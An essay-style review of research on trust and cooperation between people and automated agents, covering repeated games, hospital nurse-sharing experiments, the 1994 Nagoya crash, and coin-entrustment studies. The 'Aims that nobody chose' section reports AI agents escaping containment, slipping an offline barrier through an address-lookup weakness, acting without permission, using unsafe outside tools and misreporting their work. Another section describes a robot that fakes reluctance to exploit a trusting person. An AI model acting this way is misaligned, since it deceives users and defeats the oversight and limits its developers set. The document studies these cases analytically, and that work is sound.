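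Chiou, citing Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), writes that trusting an unknown partner and then playing tit-for-tat leads mathematically to the best outcome for both the individual and the group if the exchange lasts long enough. The nurse-sharing numbers support a weaker claim, that tit-for-tat does well if enough of the possible partners reciprocate and the parties are likely enough to meet again. Someone who plays tit-for-tat against a partner that always keeps treats 3 patients in two shifts, while someone who also keeps treats 6.

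Tit-for-tat also works badly when accidents happen. Suppose both schedulers use it and the agent's nurse gets stuck in traffic. The person takes this for a refusal and keeps their nurse on the next shift, while the agent shares. On the shift after that, the agent copies the person and keeps, while the person copies the agent and shares, and they continue to alternate. Each hospital treats 6 patients on one shift and 0 on the next, an average of 3, which is no better than if both always kept. A person who recognised the missing nurse as a failure of competence could end the cycle by sharing once more.

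A long record of sharing is also weaker evidence of good intentions than it may seem. If the person plays tit-for-tat and another shift is likely enough, an agent built to help only its own hospital's patients does best by sharing every time. Its record would match that of an agent built to help both hospitals until a shift it knew was the last, when it would stop sharing.

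## Whether an automated system can have goals of its own and defect

Many researchers would object to the idea that an agent could betray the person it works with by keeping a nurse on the last shift. A scheduling program, they would say, is not the kind of thing that betrays anyone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To defect is to serve oneself at a partner's expense, so only something with interests of its own can defect.
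2. A machine has no interests.
3. A machine therefore can't defect. It can only work or fail to work.
4. Trust makes sense only towards someone who could betray it, so people don't really trust machines. They just rely on them.

If this is right, a person deciding whether to lend the scheduler a nurse needs to know how reliable it is and nothing else.

Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, defend the second premise, writing that autonomous systems "have nothing to lose, and nothing to gain". In their view, a program may calculate a reward, but it doesn't benefit from getting one, and punishment doesn't deter it. People are usually trusted for three reasons: ability, integrity and benevolence. Only ability applies to machines, they argue, and in a machine it means just predictable performance. Any integrity or benevolence a machine has comes from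 the people who design it. Greenberg and Marble would therefore compare how reliable people think a machine is with how reliable it proves to be, instead of asking whether people's trust in it is well calibrated.

Lee and See consider trust in automation one-sided. Between two people, each is aware of the other's intentions and trust, and one may behave well to get a good response. Lee and See find no such symmetry between a person and a machine. They also regard loyalty, benevolence and shared values as the most central elements of trust between people, and these all depend on intentions, which automation lacks.

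A related objection to the word "teammate" is that robots have no humanlike mental models or sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from their teams. Experiments can test whether people accept computers as teammates, as *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) did with 56 participants. The results wouldn't settle whether machines have interests, because a person can feel loyal to a program that has none.

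Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, also object to the word "collaboration", because it implies two parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or responsibility. They think current AI systems don't fit this description, and that respect for human dignity may require distinguishing sharply between real and fake peers.

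### What the payoff table requires

The first premise is the weakest. The scheduler picks the action it calculates will most increase its own hospital's patient count. If it keeps its nurse while the person shares, the person's hospital treats nobody, just as if a selfish human scheduler had kept the nurse. The person's best response is also the same.

So we can read "serving oneself" as serving the objective the system uses to select its actions. A program can do that without a goal in Chiou's sense, which requires a mental representation.

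Punishment may change an agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't mind losing, which also weakens Greenberg and Marble's point about punishment. If the person responds to a refusal by keeping their own nurse on the next shift, the agent's patient count falls. An agent that plans several shifts ahead, or learns from its results, will take this into account and may share more often. An agent with a fixed rule will keep refusing even if the person plays tit-for-tat. A person can test an agent to find out which kind it is.

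This reading may seem too generous for a system as simple as a thermostat. A thermostat has a target and switches between two actions to reach it, but it has no information about the choices or payoffs of a person who is trying to cool the room. Saying that it defects when it heats the room tells us only that somebody has set it too high. The word "defect" becomes more useful as a system has more actions to choose from and takes more account of what its partner will do.

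The objectors are still right that it would be unreasonable to blame or resent the scheduler. Someone betrayed by a colleague may reasonably resent it, and the colleague may owe them an apology, but a payoff table alone doesn't justify the resentment or show that an apology is owed.

### An autopilot that worked against its crew

A machine can also oppose a person without making a choice that could be called defection. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, he accidentally triggered a lever at about 1,000 feet that put the aircraft into go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The engines sped up and the aircraft rose above its path to the runway. The captain told him to cancel the mode and bring the aircraft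 back down. While pushing the control wheel forward to descend, the first officer engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still on.

Two surfaces on the tail, the elevators and the much larger horizontal stabiliser, control whether the nose points up or down. The first officer pushed on the wheel, which moved the elevators to bring the nose down. The autopilot, which was set to climb, responded by tilting the stabiliser to bring the nose up. The first officer kept pushing, and the stabiliser went from about 5 degrees nose-up to its limit of about 12.

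The autopilot was off by the time the aircraft reached about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. A separate protection against stalling then added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over, unaware of the stabiliser's position, and soon decided to climb away after all. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

A push of more than 15 kilograms on the wheel would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but no amount of force would do so in the landing and go-around modes. Although the manual warned of the danger, the designers assumed that crews wouldn't keep pushing against an engaged autopilot.

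The situation resembles the game of chicken, because the worst result came when neither side gave way. The crew could have flown round and tried again if they had let the aircraft climb, or continued by hand if the autopilot had disconnected. But only the crew had a choice, because in go-around mode the autopilot had one response to a push on the wheel. Its payoff table would therefore have a single column, and the crew needed to know what that response was.

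The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's official report on the crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), lists twelve factors. One is that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change and the override function, which the Commission attributes partly to unclear descriptions in the manufacturer's manual. Another is that nothing in the cockpit directly alerted the crew to the stabiliser's abnormal position.

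The objectors' account fits this case well. Nobody would say that the autopilot betrayed the crew, and better information about how it worked might have saved them. But the crew were also trusting the judgement of engineers and managers who weren't on the aircraft and had nothing to gain from a crash. The FAA describes three similar incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which the crews recovered. In June 1993 Airbus issued a modification that would have let a pilot disconnect the autopilot by pushing on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classified the change as "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the flight computers next needed repair. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission counts both the classification and the missing modification among the causes.

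### Working with somebody else's machine

Employers and software companies may have different goals from the people who use their machines. Evans and colleagues expect most people's AI "co-workers" to belong to their employers. In their view, a machine may have much freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one person always chooses those goals, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with it.

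They offer this as a reason not to speak of collaboration, but it is also a reason to expect conflicts like the one over the nurses. Suppose a company owns the neighbouring hospital, earns a fee for each patient treated there, and uses its scheduler to increase the number of patients. When the scheduler keeps its nurse, the person's hospital loses patients and the company gains fees. The company has the interests that the second premise says a machine lacks, and the person has to decide whether to trust the company rather than the scheduler.

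Reliability figures are little help with that decision. A scheduler that always keeps its nurse is perfectly reliable. Someone who knows this can protect their own hospital by not lending, without trusting the scheduler, but they can't learn from the figure alone whom it was built to help. An owner can also change the objective. If the company first gives the person's patients half weight and later drops them from the calculation in a software update, the scheduler's past loans are no longer good evidence about whether it will lend again.

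Greenberg and Marble helped build a virtual-reality experiment in which a person and a robot had to work together to escape from a room, and the robot could either save or betray the person. Any betrayal would have been the experimenters' doing, but the participant would still have fallen into a pit.

### A robot that takes advantage of trust

A penalty for effort and a model of how people learn may be enough to make a robot mislead people, even if its designer didn't program it to. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows this with a small game about setting a table.

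The game has two rounds. In each round, either the robot or the person, but not both, can bring up to two plates to the table. At the end, each gets 1 point for every plate on the table, no matter who brought it. Whoever carries plates in a round also loses points equal to their effort weight times the square of the number carried in that round. In the example, the weight is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both weights, but the person knows only their own.

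A second plate in the same round adds 1 point and subtracts three times the carrier's weight from the carrier's score, because the square of the number of plates rises from 1 to 4. Carrying it is therefore worthwhile if the weight is below 1/3. If the person knew the robot's weight, the robot would bring two plates in each round. The robot would get 4 − 0.2 × 8, or 2.4, and the person would get 4 without carrying any plates.

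Suppose instead that the robot brings one plate in the first round and stops. A trusting person, in Losey and Sadigh's sense, assumes that the robot behaves as it would if its weight were common knowledge. The person therefore infers from the one plate that the weight is above 1/3, meaning that carrying is hard for the robot, and brings two plates in the second round. The robot gets 3 − 0.2, or 2.8, and the person gets 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 2.

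The robot has gained 0.4 points and the person has lost 2. This is defection by the payoff definition, even though the robot feels no laziness and its programmers never wrote an instruction to mislead. But they chose the effort weight and the model of the person, so the person is really trusting the programmers.

Suspicion sometimes protects the person. If they have good reason to think that carrying is easy for the robot, and allow that it may be bluffing, a single plate doesn't convince them, and the robot does best by bringing all four. But if they start by treating every value of the weight from 0 to 1.5 as equally likely, the bluff works even if they are suspicious.

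The game also weakens Lee and See's point about symmetry. The robot keeps an estimate of what the person believes and chooses its actions partly to change that belief. Its behaviour therefore depends on the person's trust, as a human partner's might, though it may not be aware of the person in any richer sense.

In a second game, misleading behaviour leaves both parties better off. A robot and a simulated person push a table towards a goal, and each is penalised for the table's final distance from the goal and for its own effort. The simulated person at first believes that the robot gives effort little weight, between 0.05 and 0.15, when the actual weight averages 5. After each move, the simulated person adjusts this estimate to fit what the robot did.

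The robot begins by pulling the table away from the goal. The person's estimate of the robot's effort weight rises sharply, so the person takes over most of the work early. The pull takes the robot some effort, but the table ends up closer to the goal, and both finish with a lower cost than they do when the robot pushes towards the goal throughout. It probably helps that the person's first estimate was far too low, so the pull moved it in the right direction.

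Whether this is exploitation depends on the comparison. The person isn't worse off than with a robot that pushes straight ahead, so in terms of payoffs the robot hasn't defected against them. For the plates, Losey and Sadigh instead compare a trusting person with a suspicious one facing the same kind of robot. They didn't simulate a suspicious person pushing the table, but such a person might have done better than the trusting one. If the simulated person doesn't learn from the pull, the trick wastes effort and can leave the robot worse off than if it had pushed normally.

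Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot. The robot either helped throughout or started by unbalancing the pendulum to get the volunteer more involved. The volunteers did more when the robot unbalanced the pendulum, but it stayed upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, they rated their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright at 5.60 for the helpful version and 3.45 for the other, although both had that goal. Yet they felt they understood the two versions about equally well. The study is evidence, though from only ten people, that such behaviour misleads people. It doesn't show that a robot would work out the behaviour for itself, because the researchers had scripted it.

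Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot feigning reluctance could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave the patient doing too little. If the patient's recovery counts as part of their payoff, the robot may be serving the patient, though the patient might reasonably want to be told about the pretense.

### Aims that nobody chose

People may not always choose a machine's goals, although Evans and colleagues write that they do. The designers of a trained system choose what to reward and which situations to train it on, but they don't specify the resulting behaviour. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system learns from records in which the neighbouring hospital asked for a nurse only when everyone was busy. Refusing was best every time, so the system learns to refuse, and it does so even on quiet afternoons when its hospital has a nurse to spare. Nobody wanted these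 extra refusals, and they don't raise the patient count.

The National Academies committee calls this type of problem concept drift, meaning that current situations differ from those in training, and warns that it can harm both trust and goal alignment. The committee also supposes that truly independent agents could always choose to violate their orders. Its examples of AI teammates whose goals we shouldn't take for granted are the fictional HAL 9000 and Murderbot.

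The scheduler's refusal may reflect only a faulty pattern of behavior. We could more naturally say the system had a goal if it found a new way to reach the same result whenever someone blocked the old one. Some AI agents did find ways around barriers in 2026, though it is harder to say what result they were pursuing.

According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The break-in alone doesn't show whether the models were carrying out a task OpenAI had set them or pursuing a goal nobody had chosen. Hugging Face had no joint task with the models, so a payoff table for the models and their users would leave it out.

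Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a second incident, on 20 September. OpenAI had meant to keep an agent offline during training, but the agent used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. This agent looks more goal-directed than the refusing scheduler because it got round a barrier, but it may only have been trying to finish its assigned task.

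A week later, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to tests in which the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done.

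One possible explanation, which doesn't require the model to have separate interests of its own, is that it pursued the user's task too hard. According to Mint, the model was less likely than before to ease off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A user wants the task finished and the limits respected. If training rewards finishing the task more strongly than respecting the limits, the model's objective will match the user's on most tasks but differ when a limit gets in the way.

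The inaccurate reports are harder to explain this way, since users generally want to know what an agent has done. Training that rewarded the appearance of finished work could produce them, but that is speculation. Inaccurate reports also make the other problems worse. In the handover problem, the person could believe the agent's message because the agent gained nothing from a false one. A user who can't rely on an agent's account of its actions has to check the work some other way or give the agent less access.

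A user of such an agent can't simply trust the designers' intentions, because the designers didn't intend this behaviour. The user has to trust the developer to look for it and to hold back a product that shows it, even when releasing the product would make money. OpenAI did hold this one back. But a developer is a company and clearly has interests of its own, and it is in the position of the trustee in a sequential trust game, who moves second and can gain by letting the other party down.

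## The hospital scheduling experiments

When a neighbouring agent refuses to lend a nurse, a person usually can't tell whether the agent's owner, its training or a fixed rule is responsible, but they still have to decide whether to keep lending their own nurses. Chiou studied this decision in three experiments with 122 people, using the hospital microworld. *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience* (Chiou and Lee, 2016) reports the first two. *Negotiated and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation* (Chiou, Lee and Su, 2019) compares two ways of exchanging staff. The details below come from the dissertation.

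### Rushes that take turns

Each hospital had six rooms and started with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse, and on average half also needed a doctor and the other half a surgeon. Treatment took 60 seconds. Each waiting room held six patients, and the hospital turned away anyone who arrived when it was full. The participant could count their own waiting patients but saw only a colour for the agent's waiting room: green for one or two patients, yellow for three or four, and red for five or six.

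Each trial lasted 8 minutes and consisted of five 96-second intervals. Two patients arrived in a slow interval, five in a medium one and eight in a fast one. Whenever one hospital had its fast interval, the other had its slow one.

Each patient occupies a nurse for 60 seconds, so three nurses can treat at most 4.8 patients in one interval. Eight patients need five nurses, while two patients need slightly more than one. The quiet hospital can therefore spare one nurse, and nearly a second, when the other is short-staffed. Together, the hospitals receive ten patients in every interval, and their six nurses can treat 9.6. Their combined load never surges, so the schedulers only have to move staff to where the patients are.

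This situation is much milder than the one in the nurse-sharing table. Lending an idle nurse here does little harm as long as she comes back in time. Chiou designed the demand this way to keep conflict low and give the pair a fairly clear solution.

The instructions were to "treat as many patients as possible". If participants asked whether that included cooperating with the agent, the experimenter repeated the goal and said that how to reach it was up to them. Everyone received 10 dollars for the hour, so nobody earned more by keeping staff.

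### Lending on request

In the first two experiments, staff moved only if one scheduler asked for them and the other agreed, which Chiou calls negotiated exchange. Participants had to answer the agent's requests before doing anything else. Thirty-six people had a slow period followed by a rush, and another 36 had the rush first. Each person played two trials with a high-cooperation agent and two with a low-cooperation agent, and half of each group started with the low-cooperation agent.

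The agents decided whether to lend by chance, with odds that depended on how many patients they had waiting.

| Patients waiting at the agent's hospital | High-cooperation agent accepts | Low-cooperation agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 0% |

The high-cooperation agent asked for staff only after checking that the participant had the person it needed available. The low-cooperation agent asked whenever it was short, so it interrupted more often. Chiou points out that even this agent was not a competitor, since it could have demanded every nurse and returned none. The experiments therefore compare an agent that shares a lot with one that shares less.

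In the first experiment, people accepted 35.8 per cent of the high-cooperation agent's valid requests (requests for staff they had) and 23 per cent of the low-cooperation agent's. The high-cooperation agent accepted 54 per cent of the participants' requests, and the low-cooperation agent accepted 28 per cent. People lent less readily than either agent, but they lent more readily to the agent that lent more. They made more requests to the low-cooperation agent, so they didn't take advantage of the high-cooperation agent by asking it for staff more often and then refusing to give them back.

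The pairs treated more patients with the high-cooperation agent in both experiments. The difference was reliable but small in the first experiment, partly because staff idle at one hospital often worked at the other. The low-cooperation agent's hospital also did better than the high-cooperation agent's, which made up for some of what the participant's hospital lost.

The task itself could have produced some of the apparent reciprocity between participants and the agent. Borrowed staff stayed where they were until the other hospital asked for them back, so a participant who had borrowed two nurses had more to lend, whatever they thought of the agent. An agent that lends more freely would also raise the joint score even if people ignored its behaviour. Chiou acknowledges that the experiments can't separate the social effect of the agent's behaviour from the sharing that the task induces.

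Chiou also treats a loan as a sign of trust, because the lender gives up spare staff without knowing whether they will return. The risk is real, but people can lend without trusting. In the third experiment, she gave people a 20-item questionnaire about how trusting they were in general, and their answers didn't account for a significant part of any result. A general disposition is different from trust in this particular agent, but the experiments still provide much more evidence about lending than about trust.

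### Too busy to ask

People who started with the rush asked for help late. Their requests peaked towards the end of the rush, whereas in the first experiment requests had peaked halfway through. Chiou attributes the delay to cognitive tunnelling, a narrowing of attention that happens when demand is unexpectedly high. They concentrated on putting patients in rooms and neglected to borrow staff. By the time they asked, they had a backlog, and the agent's own rush was about to begin.

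However, they kept accepting the agent's requests. Chiou concludes that cooperation may have proactive and responsive sides, and that a heavy workload harmed only the proactive side.

The order of the rushes also changed the kind of risk people took. Participants whose hospitals were quiet at the start lent staff first and hoped for a return, like the trustor in a sequential trust game. Those with an early rush borrowed first and later had to decide whether to repay, like the trustee. They gave both agents over a third more staff than they had received, although a selfish trustee would have kept the staff. They could easily spare the staff because their own hospitals were quiet by then, and after the first trial with an agent they knew there might be another.

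### Giving without being asked

If people under pressure forget to ask, a designer might remove the need to ask. The third experiment used reciprocal exchange, in which each scheduler could send staff to the other at any time, but neither could request staff or refuse them. Chiou had a second reason to expect it to help. Molm and colleagues had found that it produces stronger trust between people than negotiated exchange does, because the giver acts with no guarantee of a return.

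Fifty new participants each played two trials with the rush first, 25 with a high-cooperation agent and 25 with a low-cooperation one. The agents gave staff with the same percentages as before, but now differed in which staff they sent. The high-cooperation agent sent a kind of staff that the participant had run out of, if it had one free. The low-cooperation agent sent a random free staff member if the participant had run out of any kind. Because the high-cooperation agent was more selective, it had fewer chances to give, and both agents gave about the same number of staff. The low-cooperation agent therefore differed mainly in ignoring which kind of staff the participant needed, whereas in the earlier experiments it had lent less.

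The pairs treated 35.97 patients on average, compared with 32.61 under negotiated exchange. The negotiated-exchange average comes from the first two trials of the experiment in which people also had the rush first. The gain of about 3.4 patients is unlikely to be due to chance, and the pairs also transferred more staff to each other. People who received help during their rush without having to ask were also better able to help when the agent's rush came.

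It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the new rule, because Chiou had also redesigned the interface and the new agents worked faster. They paused for 4 seconds before a decision, whereas the earlier ones had taken 8 seconds to assign a patient or staff member. A faster agent can treat more patients even if nobody shares anything. Chiou says she can't attribute the improvement to the exchange structure alone. The better timing of people's gifts is stronger evidence for her explanation, because a faster agent wouldn't obviously cause people to send staff when the agent needed them.

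Even the higher average doesn't prove that the pairs gained by working together. Chiou simulated a very fast scheduler whose patients always arrived just as the right staff became free. Without sharing, it could treat 21 patients when the rush came early and 16 when it came late, or 37 in total. Only a score of 38 or more therefore proves that sharing helped, though it may well have helped pairs that scored below 37, because most people are slower and less lucky than the simulated scheduler.

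Before the analysis, Chiou removed and replaced two further participants who had never given the agent anything. Leaving them out makes people look somewhat more cooperative than they were, but two low scores could not account for the whole difference between the exchange structures. Both people had scored fairly high on the trust questionnaire and understood that the hospitals depended on each other. One told the researcher that they had been going so fast that they forgot about the other agent. In a payoff table this would be defection, although the person may never have made a decision not to share.

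### More returned, less achieved

Chiou measured reciprocity as the number of staff a participant gave minus the number they received, as a percentage of the number received. Someone who receives 10 and gives 12 scores +20 per cent. Participants never scored higher with the agent they cooperated with more, so reciprocity was not a good guide to cooperation.

| Experiment | With the high-cooperation agent | With the low-cooperation agent |
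|---|---|---|
| Negotiated, slow period first | −19% | +10% |
| Negotiated, rush first | +36% | +38% |
| Reciprocal, rush first | +5 to +6% | +13 to +18% |

In the top row, a generous agent is harder to match. In an invented example, the high-cooperation agent lends a participant ten staff and gets eight back, while the low-cooperation agent lends four and gets five back. The participant has lent more to the first agent but scores −20 per cent with it and +25 per cent with the second. Timing also affects the score, because people whose rush came late did most of their borrowing towards the end and had little chance to return anything before the trial stopped.

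The scores in the middle row are almost equal. They are high partly because these pairs exchanged few staff to begin with, so a few extra loans made a large percentage difference.

Under reciprocal exchange, the extra returns to the low-cooperation agent did little good and probably some harm. During the rush, many participants put a patient in a room with only one of the two staff members the patient needed and waited for the other. This emptied their pool of spare staff, which the agents treated as a sign that the participants needed help. The low-cooperation agent then sent whoever was free. A participant waiting for a surgeon might get a doctor they couldn't use and send the doctor back. Participants had to acknowledge each arrival with a click, and each return took several more, while patients were waiting.

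These returns count as reciprocity, even though they didn't help treat any patients. They also came when participants most needed to keep their staff. Later, when the agent had its own rush, participants sent less to the low-cooperation agent than to the high-cooperation one.

Counting transfers also misses cases where keeping staff was cooperative. A scheduler in a rush who keeps a borrowed nurse until the rush is over may help the pair more than one who sends her straight back. Chiou suggests that participants may even have returned some staff to communicate, since sending staff was their only signal. One participant described "a burden needing to deal with someone else when you can't communicate".

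The joint scores with the two agents were nearly the same in this experiment, so the damage was too small to show in the totals. The main evidence that reciprocity can work against the joint task is when people returned staff and how few of those staff were immediately useful.

### Restraint that nobody noticed

In the third experiment, the high-cooperation agent helped mainly by not sending people the wrong staff, but participants gave it little credit for this. When Chiou asked afterwards about the neighbouring agent, one participant who had worked with the high-cooperation agent said that it seemed to think the same way they did, sending staff when it wasn't busy and returning what it didn't want. Another, who had worked with the low-cooperation agent, also found that agent similar to themselves. Each participant met only one agent in this experiment, so they couldn't compare a careful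 agent with a careless one. Someone running a busy hospital would also find it hard to notice that the agent had not sent the wrong staff.

About 13 participants talked about how capable the agent was. One put their own patients first even when the other hospital's waiting room was red, because they feared the agent would not use the extra staff properly. At first, the agents did leave many of the staff they received unused, but largely because people had sent the wrong kind.

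Chiou studied what she calls collegiality, which concerns the intentions an agent signals towards a peer who shares its goal. The participant worried instead about competence. That worry leads to the same refusals as a fear that the agent would never return a nurse, and Chiou leaves open how judgements of intention and competence affect each other.

One way to separate them is to ask people about each partner directly. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) reports studies in which people in the United States played a coin-collecting game online. In the first study, they played an episode with one co-player and answered questions about how they perceived it. They then did the same with a second co-player and said which of the two they preferred. The game showed no running score, so they had to judge their partners mostly from the play. The hospital experiments included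 no comparable ratings of the agent.

The experiments also had no human partner for comparison. All the participants knew that an automated agent ran the other hospital, and Chiou doesn't speculate about how they would have treated a person. The earlier studies she cites had mixed results on whether people treat machines as they treat each other. Most of her participants were young adults living or working near one university, and mistakes had no consequences for them outside the game.

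### When both hospitals are busy

One hospital was always quiet while the other was in a rush, so the experiments provide little evidence of what people do when helping the agent would hurt their own patients. Chiou proposes a version in which the demand patterns conflict, so people must decide whether to share when they have no staff to spare.

Making the two rushes coincide would not be enough to produce a prisoner's dilemma. Sixteen patients would arrive in 96 seconds and need ten nurses, but the two hospitals have only six between them. When all the nurses are busy, lending one helps the neighbour about as much as it hurts the lender, so refusing would not lower the pair's total. Refusal is a failure of cooperation only if the loan is worth more to the borrower than to the lender. This would be true if one hospital had several patients waiting for a surgeon and the other had a surgeon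 with only one patient to treat. The task already includes different kinds of staff, so an experimenter could create this situation by controlling which patients arrive.

Nobody appears to have published such a version of the hospital task. The closest later work is probably a space rover game in Li (2023), *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, another dissertation that John Lee supervised. The game's first stage concerns trust in an AI teammate's performance. In the second, the AI decides how much power to allocate to the team, which tests trust in its purpose. Li also had the AI violate people's trust and then try to repair it, and stresses the importance of addressing violations of trust in its purpose.

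Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee have since proposed that a machine should put shared goals first, even when they conflict with the goals of the person it works with. In the hospital experiments, such an agent could refuse a participant's request for a surgeon because more patients need one elsewhere. This is one of five preliminary criteria for judging how well a machine responds to people. Chiou and Lee had not yet tested the criteria with participants when they described them.

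## Other experiments on cooperation with machines

In the hospital experiments, neither scheduler had much to gain by letting the other down, and every participant knew their partner was a machine. Other researchers have used simpler games in which players can gain by defecting, and several have compared machine partners with human ones. Someone who lends a nurse may trust the partner, feel generous or just have a nurse to spare, so it helps to start with a game that measures trust and cooperation separately.

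### The coin entrustment game

Wu and colleagues used the coin game mentioned earlier, in which coins double if the partner returns them. Each player starts every round with 10 coins and entrusts between 1 and 10 of them to the other. Both players see the amounts before deciding what to return. If one player entrusts 3 coins and the other 5, and both return what they received, they finish with 13 and 15. If the first player keeps the 5 coins while the second returns the 3, they finish with 18 and 5.

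In a single round, a player always loses coins by returning them but can gain coins by entrusting them. Each entrusted coin gains the player one coin if the partner returns it and loses one if not, so entrusting more raises the player's expected total when the chance of a return is above one half. A selfish player could therefore entrust all 10 coins to a reliable partner and still keep everything the partner sent.

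Wu and colleagues recruited 230 people online to play 16 rounds, without telling them how many there would be. They told some participants that the opponent was human and the rest that it was a robot, but everyone played against the same program. In the "human" version, it paused before some moves to look like a person thinking. The program returned coins unless the participant had kept them twice in a row. If nobody had defected before round 8, it kept the coins in that round.

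Both groups began by entrusting an average of 5.0 coins. Just before the planned betrayal, people who believed they were playing a robot entrusted an average of 7.2, and those who believed they were playing a human entrusted 6.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that people came to trust robots more. However, the degrees of freedom suggest that their statistical test examined whether trust changed differently over the rounds, not whether one group trusted more overall. *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework* (Paeng, Wu and Boerkoel, 2016), a shorter paper on the online game, reports that the difference was largest after round 8, when people regained trust in the "robot" but not in the "human".

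The two groups returned coins at almost the same rate, and the betrayal hardly changed that. People protected themselves by entrusting fewer coins, not by keeping their partner's. In a questionnaire, they rated humans as slightly more trustworthy than robots, by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, even though they had entrusted more coins to the robot. As in Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, people's stated trust in a machine can differ from how much they rely on it.

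Wu and colleagues suspect that people want to dominate other people but not robots. Of the participants facing a supposed human, 24 per cent said their main aim was to beat the opponent, compared with 9 per cent of those facing a robot. But when the first group imagined playing a robot, 31 per cent said they would want to beat it, which weakens this explanation.

The researchers also ran the game in a laboratory with 32 students, half of whom played against a small humanoid robot that stood on the table and spoke its moves. Trust followed a similar pattern, but the difference was not reliable. After the betrayal, cooperation with the robot fell to 8 percentage points below cooperation with the supposed human, a difference of one or two people in groups of 16.

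*The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023) used the same game to test whether a robot should show feelings. One version of the robot smiled and said "Hooray!" when a participant returned its coins, and looked sad when the participant kept them. The other version stayed neutral. Both returned the participant's coins in every round except round 8, and then said they had tried too hard to maximise their own coins.

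People entrusted an average of 6.38 coins to the emotional robot and 6.88 to the neutral one. They returned the emotional robot's coins 71 per cent of the time and the neutral robot's 82 per cent of the time. They also reported more anxiety after playing with the emotional robot. The published significance levels overstate the evidence, because they match a test that treats all 656 decisions as independent, when only 41 people made them. Becker and colleagues had also excluded three participants who misjudged whether their robot was emotional.

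In the neutral group, 95 per cent returned the coins in round 15 but only 62 per cent in round 16, the last round. Nobody had told them when the game would end, but some may have guessed. If so, they defected once the robot could no longer respond, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

### Predicting trust from the payoffs

Razin and Feigh asked how well payoffs alone predict when people will trust. One of their measures, commitment, is a party's control over its own result, meaning what it gains on average by trusting. A good alternative reduces commitment. For example, if a third hospital offers to lend a nurse unconditionally, a person has less to gain by dealing with the scheduler at the hospital next door.

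The other measure is a trust index, which they adapted from the psychologist Gottman's research on intimate relationships:

trust index = 1/2 + own control / (2 × partner control)

In one case, the person first decides whether to lend a nurse, and the agent then decides whether to share. Lending brings the person's hospital 5 patients if the agent shares and 0 if it keeps, while keeping the nurse always brings 3. Lending averages 2.5, so the person's own control is 2.5 − 3, or −0.5. Partner control is 2.5, because the person averages 4 when the agent shares and 1.5 when it keeps. The index is 0.5 − 0.5/5, or 0.4. Razin and Feigh describe trust as freely given when the index is above 0.5. Below that, the trustor would lean towards not trusting, and the partner's power to reward trust has to overcome that leaning.

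In this example, the person should lend if the agent is at least 60 per cent likely to share, and this break-even probability equals 1 minus the index. The same relation holds whenever the payoff for not trusting doesn't depend on what the partner does. In those cases, the index contains the same information as the break-even probability, even though the two have different origins.

Razin and Feigh first tested their measures on data from a competition to predict people's choices in games. The data covered 240 games played by 116 business school students, who were paid according to one randomly chosen game. After removing the games that didn't involve trust, they used 47 to fit their models and 59 to test them. Predictions based on the assumption that both players are selfish and reason backwards from the last move accounted for 75.3 per cent of the variation in trust and 97.6 per cent of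 the variation in whether trustees honoured it.

Models of the decision to trust did better when they used the new measures than when they were based on fairness or equality. The most important measure was the trustee's commitment, which in these games is half of what the trustee gains by honouring trust instead of breaking it. The trust index came second. The students were therefore looking mainly at whether their partner had a reason to betray them, that is, whether their goals conflicted. The payoff for not trusting was the same in every game, so the success of the index shows only that people trusted more when a lower chance of a good outcome was enough to make trusting worthwhile.

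For a second experiment, Razin and Feigh wrote 34 scenarios, such as asking a stranger to watch one's luggage or following a robot's directions in a fire. Sixty people each read eight of them, half with a human partner and half with a machine, and decided whether to trust the partner. The selfish prediction now accounted for only 55.6 per cent of the variation. Classifiers using the new measures matched up to 100 per cent of the decisions they had been fitted to, but the method that scored 100 per cent looks for similar cases and can achieve this by memorising them. Errors were much larger on decisions held back for testing, though the new measures still did better than the older ones.

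The models fitted about equally well for human and machine partners. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that people treat the two alike, because most participants said they had paid more attention to the payoff table than to the story, and someone who reads only the numbers may barely notice that the partner is a robot. The participants also always played the trustor, so they could never exploit a machine that trusted them.

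### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

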